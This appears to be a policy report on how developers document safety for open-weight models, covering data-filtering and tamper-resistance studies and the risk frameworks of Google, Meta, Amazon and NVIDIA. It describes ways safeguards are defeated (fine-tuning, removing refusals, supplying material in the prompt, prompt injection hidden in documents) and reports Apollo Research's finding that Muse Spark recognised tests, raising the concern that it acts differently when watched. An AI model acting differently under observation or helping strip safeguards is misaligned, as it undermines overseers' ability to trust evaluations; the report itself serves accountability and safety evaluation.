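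Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

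How serious this is depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search engine can supply the dangerous text, a person could read it without the model's help. But a model might still explain the text or apply it to a particular problem. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a field might be worse at finding and using such material, as people who lack that knowledge are, but they know of no direct test on large models.

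The team also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests.

### Later tests of filtering

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested filtering on a different subject, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. In some models they also added a second safeguard. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used part of the removed text to adjust the weights so that the model became slightly worse at predicting medical text.

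They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these counts in millions. It includes token filtering, a method proposed in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that removes individual words or phrases instead of whole documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression during training |
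|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model tested, the attacker needed about 20 times as much text with suppression as with document filtering alone, and the model lost little general ability. The advantage grew with model size, which is promising because the models that most need protection are much larger.

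Fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the largest model's training, which used roughly 20 billion tokens. This would take about seven minutes at the speed of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

Document filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures, and the difference in measures probably explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical papers, which it can improve at partly by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about particular facts. A token count from one study therefore isn't a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

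Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse depending on how they set up the attack. Their runs were much shorter than the originals, with three repetitions, and they accept that filtering can still be useful. But the result is a good reason to treat the 10,000 steps as the outcome of particular attacks rather than a guaranteed minimum.

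*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests another approach, confining unwanted knowledge to one part of a model during training and then removing that part. The researchers tested it only on models of 64 million and 254 million parameters. They expect it, like data filtering, to be weak when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

None of these filtering experiments used a model near the size of the largest American releases. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may need more extensive filtering because they can learn more from each example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the effectiveness of open-weight safeguards against real attacks as uncertain.

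### Whether filtering can work for cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on biology. They suspect that it works for precise facts found in only a small share of a model's training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language.

Hacking draws on specific facts about software flaws, but also on ordinary programming and on knowledge that defenders need. Casper and colleagues therefore leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

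*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with refusals. A rule based on the topic of a request is not enough, because the same help can serve a defender or an attacker. A data filter has even less information, since it has only the document and no request.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses a keyword list to identify practical hacking text. The list includes basic processor instructions, which appear in almost any compiled program, and nmap, a network scanner that defenders also use. A filter that deleted every document with such terms would remove a lot of ordinary programming and security teaching. The researchers instead kept hazardous sentences in the text, put a special marker in front of them, and tried this on a 14-billion-parameter model. Since the model still trains on those sentences, its developer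 would have to show that fine-tuning doesn't easily bring out the hazardous knowledge.

Unlearning is another option. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a new method that reduced how much cybersecurity knowledge models recovered under attack. But the test was a knowledge quiz, and an attacker needs a model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer.

Information in the prompt is also a bigger problem in cybersecurity. When Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox, the model worked from security fixes that were already public. A filter on the training data can't remove a fix that appears after training, and a model that reads code well can study the fix when it appears in the prompt. A developer that cites *Deep Ignorance* to support a cybersecurity filter is therefore relying on evidence about a different kind of knowledge.

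### Questions for a model card

"We filtered the data" can mean almost any clean-up of a training set. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of how they had evaluated the results.

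| Question about "we filtered the data" | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which subjects did the filter target? | Named fields, such as virology, and the rule for what counted as dangerous |
| How much did it remove, and at which stages? | Shares of documents or tokens, including later training and any text that another AI model wrote |
| Did the model end up knowing less? | Scores beside those of a similar model without the filter |
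| How quickly could it relearn the subject? | Scores after fine-tuning on the missing material, with the amount of text and number of steps |
| Can it use the information when someone supplies it? | Results with relevant documents in the prompt |
| What useful knowledge did it lose? | Scores in neighbouring fields as well as general ones |

Later training stages are easy to overlook. If a developer filters the main training text but then has the model learn from an unfiltered "teacher" model, some of the filtered knowledge could return. Comparing the model with an unfiltered one matters because a filter can remove a lot of text and have little effect, as OpenAI found when it cut the biology data for gpt-oss.

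The phrase "robust safeguards" is vague, since it may mean only that the safeguards withstand prompts meant to get around refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with safeguards removed.

| Question about "robust safeguards" | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Do the safeguards resist clever prompts or changes to the weights? | A separate result for each |
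| What did the testers try, and for how long? | The kinds of change, the number of settings, the training steps and the amount of data |
| Did they measure refusal or capability? | Scores for the accuracy of dangerous answers as well as the refusal rate |
| Was the altered model still useful? | General ability before and after the attack |
| Would an undefended model have done any worse? | Results for an undefended copy under the same attack |
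| Did the result hold up when they repeated it? | Several runs, preferably on more than one model |
| Who ran the attack? | A named outside tester, or enough detail for someone else to repeat it |

The checklist's separate item on durability requires a test in which someone tried to undo the safeguard, so good answers about a filter are not enough to satisfy it.

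## Google, Meta and Amazon: whether each applied its own risk framework to open models

Google, Meta and Amazon have each published a risk framework and released open-weight models. Google and Meta state that they applied their frameworks to open models, but Google relied partly on tests of stronger closed models. Amazon has published detailed risk reports on two of its hosted Nova models. It released its open-weight Ergo on 1 December 2026, and any framework evaluation of Ergo should be in the two model cards released with it.

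### Google's framework and Gemma 3

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, about five weeks before Gemma 3 came out. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. In the February 2025 version, a model reaches the CBRN level if it could significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Other levels concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A third version, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation.

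Google also recommends how tightly to guard the weights of a model that reaches each capability level, because anyone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards. The recommendations address theft, but they also mean that an open release of Gemma fits the framework only if the model stays below every level that calls for protected weights. To establish that, Google would need to show that the model lacks the capability, not just that it refuses harmful requests.

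The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible and calls for rigorous risk assessment. Google nevertheless chose what it called a "streamlined" set of tests. It reasoned that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a less capable one, and it reserved in-depth tests for models that might pose a heightened risk. Google wrote that this approach upheld its commitments under its risk framework.

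Google made an exception for CBRN knowledge, which it tested because Gemma 3 had improved at science and mathematics. It used one internal set of multiple-choice questions for biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a separate set for chemical hazards, and concluded that the models' knowledge was "low". The report gives no score, number of questions or human baseline, so the result is marked "claimed". It is a pity that Google left out the score, because it was apparently low, and a low score on such a test is one of the more informative results a developer can publish.

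Google had disclosed more in its 2024 report on Gemma 2, which gave results for hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation (the ability to acquire resources and spread without human help). The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 solved 34 of 76 challenges in a public hacking set, one of 13 in an internal set and none of 13 from the training site Hack The Box. The Gemma 3 report gives no comparable numbers for its model of the same size, which is more capable.

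Google's reasoning about stronger models is sound if the open model is weaker in every dangerous domain and the stronger model would be acceptable with its safeguards removed. The first condition was plausible for Gemma 3, whose largest version has 27 billion parameters and was well behind Google's best hosted models. The second became harder to rely on in August 2025, when Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a hosted model, had reached the framework's early-warning threshold for CBRN. A weaker open model might still be safe, but Google could no longer infer that from the hosted model's result alone.

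Outsiders can fine-tune Gemma, so a fair comparison would be between a fine-tuned Gemma and a hosted model that Google had tested without refusals. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 in roughly this way.

Most of the other safety testing for Gemma 3 concerned content. Google wrote adversarial prompts and had people label whether the answers broke its policies, and it reports few violations. According to the model card, Google ran the tests "without safety filters" and only in English. These filters are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, so the model itself could still refuse requests, which would have helped it pass.

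Google also states that it filtered Gemma 3's training data to make harmful output less likely. The model card lists child sexual abuse material and personal data among the content targeted. Gemma 3 also learned partly from a larger teacher model, so a full account of the filtering would have to cover what it learned from that model.

### What changed with Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which replaced Google's own terms. The old terms let Google restrict users who broke its prohibited-use policy. Apache 2.0 contains no such policy, so Google has fewer grounds under the licence to act against a company that builds something harmful.

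According to the Gemma 4 card, the models went through the same safety evaluations as Google's proprietary models. This is a stronger claim than Google made for Gemma 3, but "the same safety evaluations" could mean the tests for policy violations, the tests for critical capability levels, or both. In November 2025, Google published a separate Frontier Safety Framework report for its hosted Gemini 3 Pro, with findings for each domain. A similar report for Gemma 4 would show which tests Google ran. This report marks the card's statement as "claimed".

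Even if Google ran all the same tests on Gemma as on its hosted Gemini models, the results would only partly establish Gemma's risk. If both models fell just short of a critical capability level, the remaining uncertainty would matter more for Gemma, because Google could not withdraw the weights after release.

### Meta's old framework and Llama 4

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, two months before Llama 4. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and set three risk levels. Meta would stop developing a model at the Critical level, would not release one at High, and could release one at Moderate with suitable safeguards. A model counted as High if it gave someone significant help towards a catastrophic attack but was not enough by itself to make the attack possible. Meta argued in the same document for the benefits of open models, so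 it clearly had open releases in mind.

The Llama 4 card, from April 2025, describes work on both domains in a few paragraphs. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase an attacker's abilities, and red-teamed the model for violations of its content policies. For cyberattacks, Meta identified the abilities an attacker would need, then built challenges to test whether Llama 4 and similar models could automate attacks, find and exploit flaws, and carry out other harmful tasks.

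Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. The model card gives no scores for the cybersecurity challenges, and its passage on chemical and biological weapons describes the testing but not the result. Both domains are therefore marked "claimed". Meta's approach to cybersecurity is good because it starts with what an attacker would need, but nobody outside Meta can tell how close Llama 4 came to enabling a catastrophic outcome.

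Meta released several safety tools alongside Llama 4 that are useful to companies building products on the model, including Llama Guard, which screens prompts and answers. The model card also lists a channel for reporting harmful output and a program that pays people for finding flaws. Both count towards the checklist's item on arrangements after release.

### The reports on the hosted Muse Spark

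Meta's documentation became much fuller when the company moved to a hosted model. It introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 with a revised policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It also promised a new type of document, the Safety & Preparedness Report, which would contain its risk assessments, test results and reasons for deployment, and explain where its tests had fallen short. Meta said it had tested Muse Spark both before and after applying protections.

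The framework now covers loss of control (a model acting against its operators' wishes in ways they can't stop) as well as cybersecurity and chemical and biological risk. Meta concluded in the first report, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), that its "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", its own assistant. The report is dated 28 April, about three weeks after the launch.

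Meta attached similar conditions to a later version with stronger reasoning, described in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. It repeated only the most relevant tests on this version and rated it "moderate or lower risk" when "deployed within Meta AI". Meta also offered the next version to outside developers through an API on its own servers, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the framework's severe-risk domains again. Developers can use the API to build a wide range of products, but Meta still handles every request.

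Meta attributed Muse Spark's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons to training data filtering, safety training, and guardrails around the model. Only the effect of the data filtering might last in an open version, so readers would want to know how much each measure contributed.

According to the news site PulseAugur's AI-generated summary of the Muse Spark report, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. This is weak evidence for such an important claim, and the original report should take precedence. But if the summary is right, Meta considered the model acceptable because of protections that would mostly disappear in an open release.

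Some published results don't show whether Muse Spark has dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that it had a 98% refusal rate on one benchmark related to biological weapons, which is evidence about its willingness to answer, not its knowledge. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark chose harmful tools under pressure less often than other leading models on a benchmark with 5,874 scenarios. The same benchmark showed that models often pick dangerous tools they can't use, so a tendency to cause harm and the capability for it need separate tests.

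Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that a version of Muse Spark from shortly before launch showed more awareness of being tested than any other model it had observed. It often called a scenario an "alignment trap" and concluded that honesty was the right choice in a test. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results on its tendencies are less reassuring.

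### Whether Meta tested the open Muse Spark separately

In its announcement of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, Meta wrote that it had evaluated the open version under its latest framework, covering the most severe risks, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It also reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and put the detailed results in the model card on Hugging Face.

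The open-weight version differs from the hosted one mainly in its extra safety training. According to PyTorch, Meta added this training to make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta evidently recognised that its guardrails would not come with the weights. The open-weight version therefore needs a separate test, because the hosted version has both different training and different system guardrails.

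The extra training mainly affects people who run the model without modifying it, unless Meta used a tamper-resistant technique and showed that it works. A high refusal rate would support Meta's description of the safeguards, but deciding whether to release the model also requires evidence of what it can do without them.

The detailed results in the model card could justify much higher marks than the announcement does. But if the card gives only refusal rates, Meta tested the open version separately and left out the tests that matter most for open weights.

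Safety training is the only change to the model that Meta describes in its announcement. Such training can make a model slightly worse at ordinary tasks, so it would be useful to compare the open and hosted versions on the same benchmarks. This would also show whether the open version is less capable in the dangerous domains or just less willing to help.

According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open shares a base model with the hosted Muse Spark 1.3. Meta had released version 1.3 in early September without saying whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Any abilities that 1.3 has and the open version lacks must come from later training. Outsiders don't have Meta's data or methods, but they know that the same base model can be trained into a stronger one. A good worst-case test of the open version would therefore try to train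 it to match 1.3.

Meta's customers use the hosted versions under terms of service, and Meta can cut off their access. The Muse Model License lets people run and alter the open version on their own machines, with restrictions aimed mostly at larger businesses. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary.

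### Muse Glimmer

Meta released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, two months before Muse Spark Open. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that advanced AI should not be controlled by a few companies or governments (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of Muse Spark, a process called distillation. A copy of the model card in Hugging Face's *Optime 30B* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, so Muse Glimmer has none of the commercial conditions on Muse Spark Open.

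Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, another copy of the card, includes Meta's framework rating of "moderate or lower risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Meta inferred the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control.

It is reasonable to infer a 30-billion-parameter model's cyber and loss-of-control risk from the larger model it learned from if that model was clearly below the threshold in both domains. Meta had reported that the larger model, Muse Spark, lacked the autonomous ability needed for Meta's cyber and loss-of-control scenarios, which would support such an inference. Muse Spark's acceptable rating for chemical and biological risk depended partly on safeguards, so it was sensible to rate that domain more directly.

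Muse Glimmer was trained on a larger model's answers, so a test of which questions it can answer correctly would be better evidence than a description of either model's training data.

### Amazon's framework

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. It crosses the AI research threshold if it could fully replace human researchers in developing models that pose severe risks.

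Amazon first runs a "maximal capability evaluation", which is meant to find the limit of what a model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon runs a "safeguards evaluation" to assess whether the company's protections reduce the risk enough for release. Senior leadership reviews the results before deciding whether to release the model.

The sections on thresholds, testing, safeguards and governance contain no separate rule for open weights, but their reasoning still applies. Amazon wants to protect the weights of a model that reaches a threshold because someone who stole them could remove its guardrails, and publishing the weights would let anyone do the same. Releasing a dangerous model with safeguards, the framework's approach for hosted models, is therefore mostly not an option for open ones.

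Amazon gives five examples of safeguards. Two of them, content filters and incident response, depend largely on hosting the model. The other three are removing dangerous training data, safety training, and training the model to resist malicious fine-tuning. The last would be the most relevant for Ergo, but most published methods for it have failed outside tests.

### The tests of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite

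Amazon has published evaluations of two hosted models under its own framework. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), which covers the second, is dated 27 January 2026, after the model became generally available. The report gives results for both models on several tests.

| Test | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
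| WMDP-Bio, a quiz related to biological weapons | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WMDP-Chem, a quiz related to chemical weapons | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA, mistakes in laboratory procedures, with answer options | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-Bench, mistakes in laboratory procedures, without options | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, problems in virology experiments | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges, unaided | 2.5% | 10% |
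| Cybench, with guidance | 7.5% | 15% |

Both Nova models outscored expert virologists on the virology test, where the experts averaged 22.1% even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues mention the experts' score to show how hard the test is, and still conclude that Nova 2.0 Lite is below Amazon's threshold. A model can outscore experts on this test and still be below the threshold, because answering questions about experiments is only part of enabling a beginner to make a weapon. But Amazon doesn't say what score on this test would have raised concern.

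Krishna and colleagues describe a "7.5% performance uplift" over earlier models on cyber challenges, by which they mean percentage points. Unaided success went from one to four out of 40 challenges, a large relative improvement from a very low base. Most of the gains came on easy challenges.

Amazon's staff also tested Nova 2.0 Lite on realistic networks from Hack The Box, first alone, then with more context, and finally with a person working alongside it. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security testing and no material help with finding and exploiting valuable new flaws. The report defines the cyber threshold in one place as enabling a "non-expert", but in another it refers to "moderately skilled actors", the framework's term. A threshold based on non-experts is easier for a developer to stay below, because a model has to do more for someone with no skills.

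Nemesys Insights, the outside firm that also tested Nova Premier, studied the CBRN risk of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants, many more than in the Nova Premier exercise. It concluded that the model was below the overall threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. The account of the study includes no figure for the improvement. Amazon responded to the finding by strengthening its filters and increasing its monitoring of relevant topics.

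METR reviewed Amazon's tests of automated AI research for both models. Amazon says the outside reviewers agreed that each model was safe for release "under the current mitigation stack", meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring.

### Why a finding behind filters doesn't carry over

Suppose that c is the chance that a model is able to give a useful answer to a dangerous question, r is the chance that it refuses, and f is the chance that a filter blocks an answer the model didn't refuse to give. If these work independently, the chance that a user gets a useful dangerous answer is

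c × (1 − r) × (1 − f)

For a hosted model with c = 0.8, r = 0.9 and f = 0.95, the result is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004, or one answer in 250. A downloader who runs the model without the filter gets a useful answer 8% of the time. If the downloader also trains away the refusals, the figure rises to 80%, 200 times the hosted rate.

A different model, with c = 0.01, r = 0.5 and f = 0.2, could have the same hosted result, since 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 is also 0.004. This model has weak safeguards but hardly any dangerous knowledge, so removing all the safeguards would raise the rate only to 1%. Someone who sees only the hosted result can't tell the two models apart. The numbers are invented, and real safeguards don't work fully independently, but any hosted test that measures only the final answers has the same problem.

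The lack of monitoring widens the difference, because someone with the weights can make thousands of attempts unnoticed. Fine-tuning on new material may also raise c itself.

In the radiological study of Nova 2.0 Lite, participants did better with the model's help, and Amazon relied on filters and monitoring to address the risk. Those measures would be absent if Amazon published the weights, so the company would first have to remove the radiological knowledge from the model or show that the help was too small to matter.

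The cyber evaluation of Nova Premier has the same weakness. Amazon's security staff tried to get the model to write malware that would evade detection, and to find unknown flaws in older versions of open-source software. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the model had "capable guardrails", because it deflected the requests itself or triggered the content filters. This finding is about safeguards and doesn't show how well the model could have written the malware.

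In the biology exercise, even the hosted version of Nova Premier often failed to refuse. It answered 44 of the prompts that experts thought it definitely should not answer, or 61% of them. The case for its safety must therefore have rested on other things, such as the incompleteness of its answers and the protections around the model.

Capability results can apply to downloaded weights if the model fails at a task even after testers remove its refusals and filters and make serious attempts to draw out the ability. The findings should still allow for gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Amazon's maximal capability evaluation is the right kind of test, provided that testers run it without the safeguards.

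### What Amazon published for Ergo

*Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Ergo came with a model card on Hugging Face, another in the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock service, and a licence that includes a use policy. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Hugging Face displays a count of 598 billion, about half the true total.

Ergo has as many active parameters as Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it too probably falls below California's compute threshold. The state's law therefore probably didn't require Amazon to publish a risk report, but Ergo could well exceed the EU's lower threshold.

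In its framework, Amazon commits to testing its frontier models before deployment and publishing information about the safety evaluation in connection with the launch, for example in a model's service card. Amazon describes Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", so the commitment should apply. The two model cards are the natural places for this information. A news story that doesn't mention an evaluation is no evidence that Amazon skipped it, since reporters may have been more interested in the price and the benchmarks.

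Ergo would need a new evaluation, because the Nova results, including Nova 2.0 Lite's four solved challenges out of 40, are from much weaker models. In Amazon's own tests, Ergo scored 74.2 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, slightly more than the 71.2 scored by OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra. It did much worse than Astra on very long tasks, scoring 20.5 to Astra's 44.9. Programming skill isn't the same as hacking skill, but OpenAI has rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so a model that comes close to it at writing software needs a serious cybersecurity test.

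Ergo's licence is fairly permissive. It allows people to use the model commercially, fine-tune it, and share or sell altered versions if they include the licence. A company that offers the model to others through an interface needs a separate agreement once its total revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $20 million in twelve months. This limit protects Amazon's hosting business and has no obvious connection to safety.

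The use policy is closer to the checklist. It prohibits fraud and attacks on other people's systems, requires human oversight for important decisions in areas such as medicine and credit, and forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. Cornelißen reported on 2 December, the day after the release, that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face.

Two of the restrictions could hinder safety research. The policy appears to forbid removing Ergo's refusals, which testers must do to measure what the model can do without them. The licence also prohibits using the model to reconstruct its training data, although extracting memorised text is one way to check whether a developer filtered out dangerous material. An explicit exception for safety testing would solve both problems without helping attackers, who can ignore the licence anyway.

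### The open releases on the checklist

The marks below are based on the Gemma 3 report and card, the Llama 4 card, the announcements of Muse Spark Open and Ergo, and the companies' frameworks. A dash means the item is undecided, not that the company published nothing. Information in the model cards for Muse Spark Open and Ergo could replace several dashes or raise a mark.

| Item | Gemma 3 | Llama 4 | Muse Spark Open | Ergo |
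|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous domains tested | Claimed, CBRN knowledge | Claimed, chemical, biological and cyber | Claimed, "most severe risks" | – |
| Tests with refusals removed | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | – | – | – | – |
| Data filtering | Claimed | Claimed, for child safety | – | – |
| Tested durability of safeguards | – | – | – | – |
| Outside review | – | – | – | – |
| A stated release rule | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
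| Arrangements after release | Claimed | Claimed | – | – |

All four are rated "claimed" for the release rule because the companies describe their thresholds in words but don't publish the scores that would reach them. For Gemma 3, Google adds that it will share models only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, a principle that outsiders cannot check.

Nova Premier's biology tests would earn the highest mark for dangerous domains, since an outside firm ran some of them and Amazon published the scores. Amazon therefore already has the staff, tests and outside partners to report on an open model to the same standard. It would need to run the same tests on Ergo with the refusals removed, and again after training it to do harm.

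## Nvidia and Ai2: what publishing training data adds to safety documentation

NVIDIA and the nonprofit research institute Ai2 publish training data and recipes as well as weights, so outsiders can examine what the models were trained on and sometimes repeat part of the training. But outsiders can't learn from the data how much a model would help someone break into a network or grow a virus. Measuring that requires a dangerous-capability test. Two searches on 6 December 2026 found no severe-risk assessment of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's largest open model.

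### How much of NVIDIA's data is public

NVIDIA (2025) wrote in its announcement of the Nemotron 3 family that developers need transparency to trust the models. The company also has a commercial reason to be open. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* points out that people who build on models tuned for NVIDIA's chips will want more of those chips.

In the model card for Ultra, NVIDIA puts the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens in 226 datasets. The main collections it has released add up to

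9.1 + 1.7 + 0.66 + 0.43 + 0.13 + 0.004 ≈ 12.0 trillion tokens

If NVIDIA counted the text the same way both times, that is about 81% of the total. The remainder includes private data from other companies, such as coding problems from HackerRank and search tasks made with Gemini 3 and GPT-5. Access to some of the released data also requires NVIDIA's approval. Anyone can download a sample of the code, mathematics and multilingual text, but people have to apply for the rest.

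The list of datasets alone shows that NVIDIA didn't exclude biology as a whole, since it includes PubMed abstracts, full medical papers and biology preprints. In later training, NVIDIA used chemistry tasks based on ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules. Google and Meta described the data for Gemma 3 and Llama 4 only in broad categories.

### Safety training for Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two main kinds of safety training. The first used about 45,000 English examples from an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super. Each paired a prompt with an answer that followed a policy for that type of request. NVIDIA translated the examples into six languages, then translated them back into English and dropped the 10% to 15% that differed too much from the original. It kept about 15,000 per language, bringing the total to about 135,000.

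In the model card, NVIDIA lists 44,091 safety examples and, separately, 132,067 multilingual ones. If the second figure includes the English examples, each of the six other languages has

(132,067 − 44,091) ÷ 6 ≈ 14,700

which fits the technical report. If it doesn't, the total is about 176,000. Someone with the dataset could settle the question by counting the rows.

NVIDIA says that Ultra supports Korean, Hindi and Brazilian Portuguese, but it didn't translate the safety examples into any of them. The model may have learned to refuse in those languages anyway. A content-safety test in each language would show whether it did.

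The second kind of training concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an AI agent reads while working for a user. NVIDIA built office tasks and hid such instructions in support tickets, résumés and medical notes. Nemotron 3 Super rewrote each hidden instruction until a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, followed it, and NVIDIA kept only the attacks that worked. Ultra then learned from a "teacher" model trained to finish the user's task and ignore the attack.

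The scoring is good because it is based on the agent's actions, with a program checking whether the agent used the tool the attacker wanted with the attacker's settings. However, the technical report's main results don't include how often the finished model resists these attacks. The training protects honest users from outsiders, but does nothing about a user who wants to cause harm.

### What NVIDIA tested

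NVIDIA's main results for Ultra cover 26 benchmarks, including programming, mathematics, office work and translation. None measures refusals or dangerous capabilities. The closest tests whether the model avoids giving false answers when it lacks the knowledge. Ultra scored 78.7 on it, and its compressed copy scored 75.5.

NVIDIA decided how far to compress the model by comparing versions on seven benchmarks, none of which measured refusals. The compressed copy, which people with less hardware will run, therefore still needs its own safety test.

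NVIDIA also published the base model, with results for knowledge, mathematics, code and similar abilities. Because the base model has no refusal training to undo, releasing it makes misuse slightly easier and also makes testing easier. However, a base model follows instructions poorly and may fail at a task that a fine-tuned version could do.

Developers who want a filter can use Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a separate model that Apertis' *Add Nemotron 3 Ultra & Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* lists alongside Ultra. In Ultra's card, NVIDIA advises against bypassing the model's guardrails without a similar replacement. This is only advice, since Ultra's OpenMDW licence is permissive.

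A high pass mark on a content-safety test can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose that a developer requires an average of 95% across 13 equally weighted categories of harm. A model with perfect scores in 12 of them needs only x in the last:

(12 × 100% + x) ÷ 13 = 95%, so x = 35%

If the last category is weapons, the model could answer almost two-thirds of the weapons requests and still pass. Even if the model scored 95% in every category, someone who made 20 independent attempts with different harmful prompts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Passing shows that the released model usually follows the developer's policy on those prompts. To learn more, a reader needs the score for each category and a separate test of whether the answers are correct and useful.

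### What NVIDIA's risk framework requires

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes the framework that NVIDIA has applied since August 2025. NVIDIA rates each model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and takes the highest rating as the model's level. A level 5 model needs a detailed risk assessment approved by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee. At level 4, the head of the business unit can approve the assessment.

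Ultra's level is unclear. Text generation alone is level 2, while a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" is level 5. Ultra is a general-purpose model, so level 5 seems right. But Simkin and colleagues also associate level 5 with "frontier" models, which they define as exceeding the most advanced models in existence. They write that NVIDIA isn't developing any, and Ultra doesn't meet the definition. In NVIDIA's own tests, the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 37.7 to Ultra's 26.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. NVIDIA gives no rating for Ultra in the main model card.

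Defining "frontier" by comparison with other models is a mistake. A model could be very good at hacking and still not count as frontier because a competitor's model was slightly better. The threshold also rises with every release, much as it does when developers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models.

NVIDIA uses the word "frontier" more loosely elsewhere. In 2026, it announced a coalition of AI labs that would develop "frontier open models", the first of which would be the basis for Nemotron 4. The two searches on 6 December found no newer framework for this plan.

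The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that are harder to detect or predict, so the total runs from 1 to 64. The formula doesn't account for how many people a hazard would harm. A hazard in the lowest frequency category can't score more than 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it would kill millions. This makes the formula badly suited to biological weapons, though it may work well for faults in a warehouse robot.

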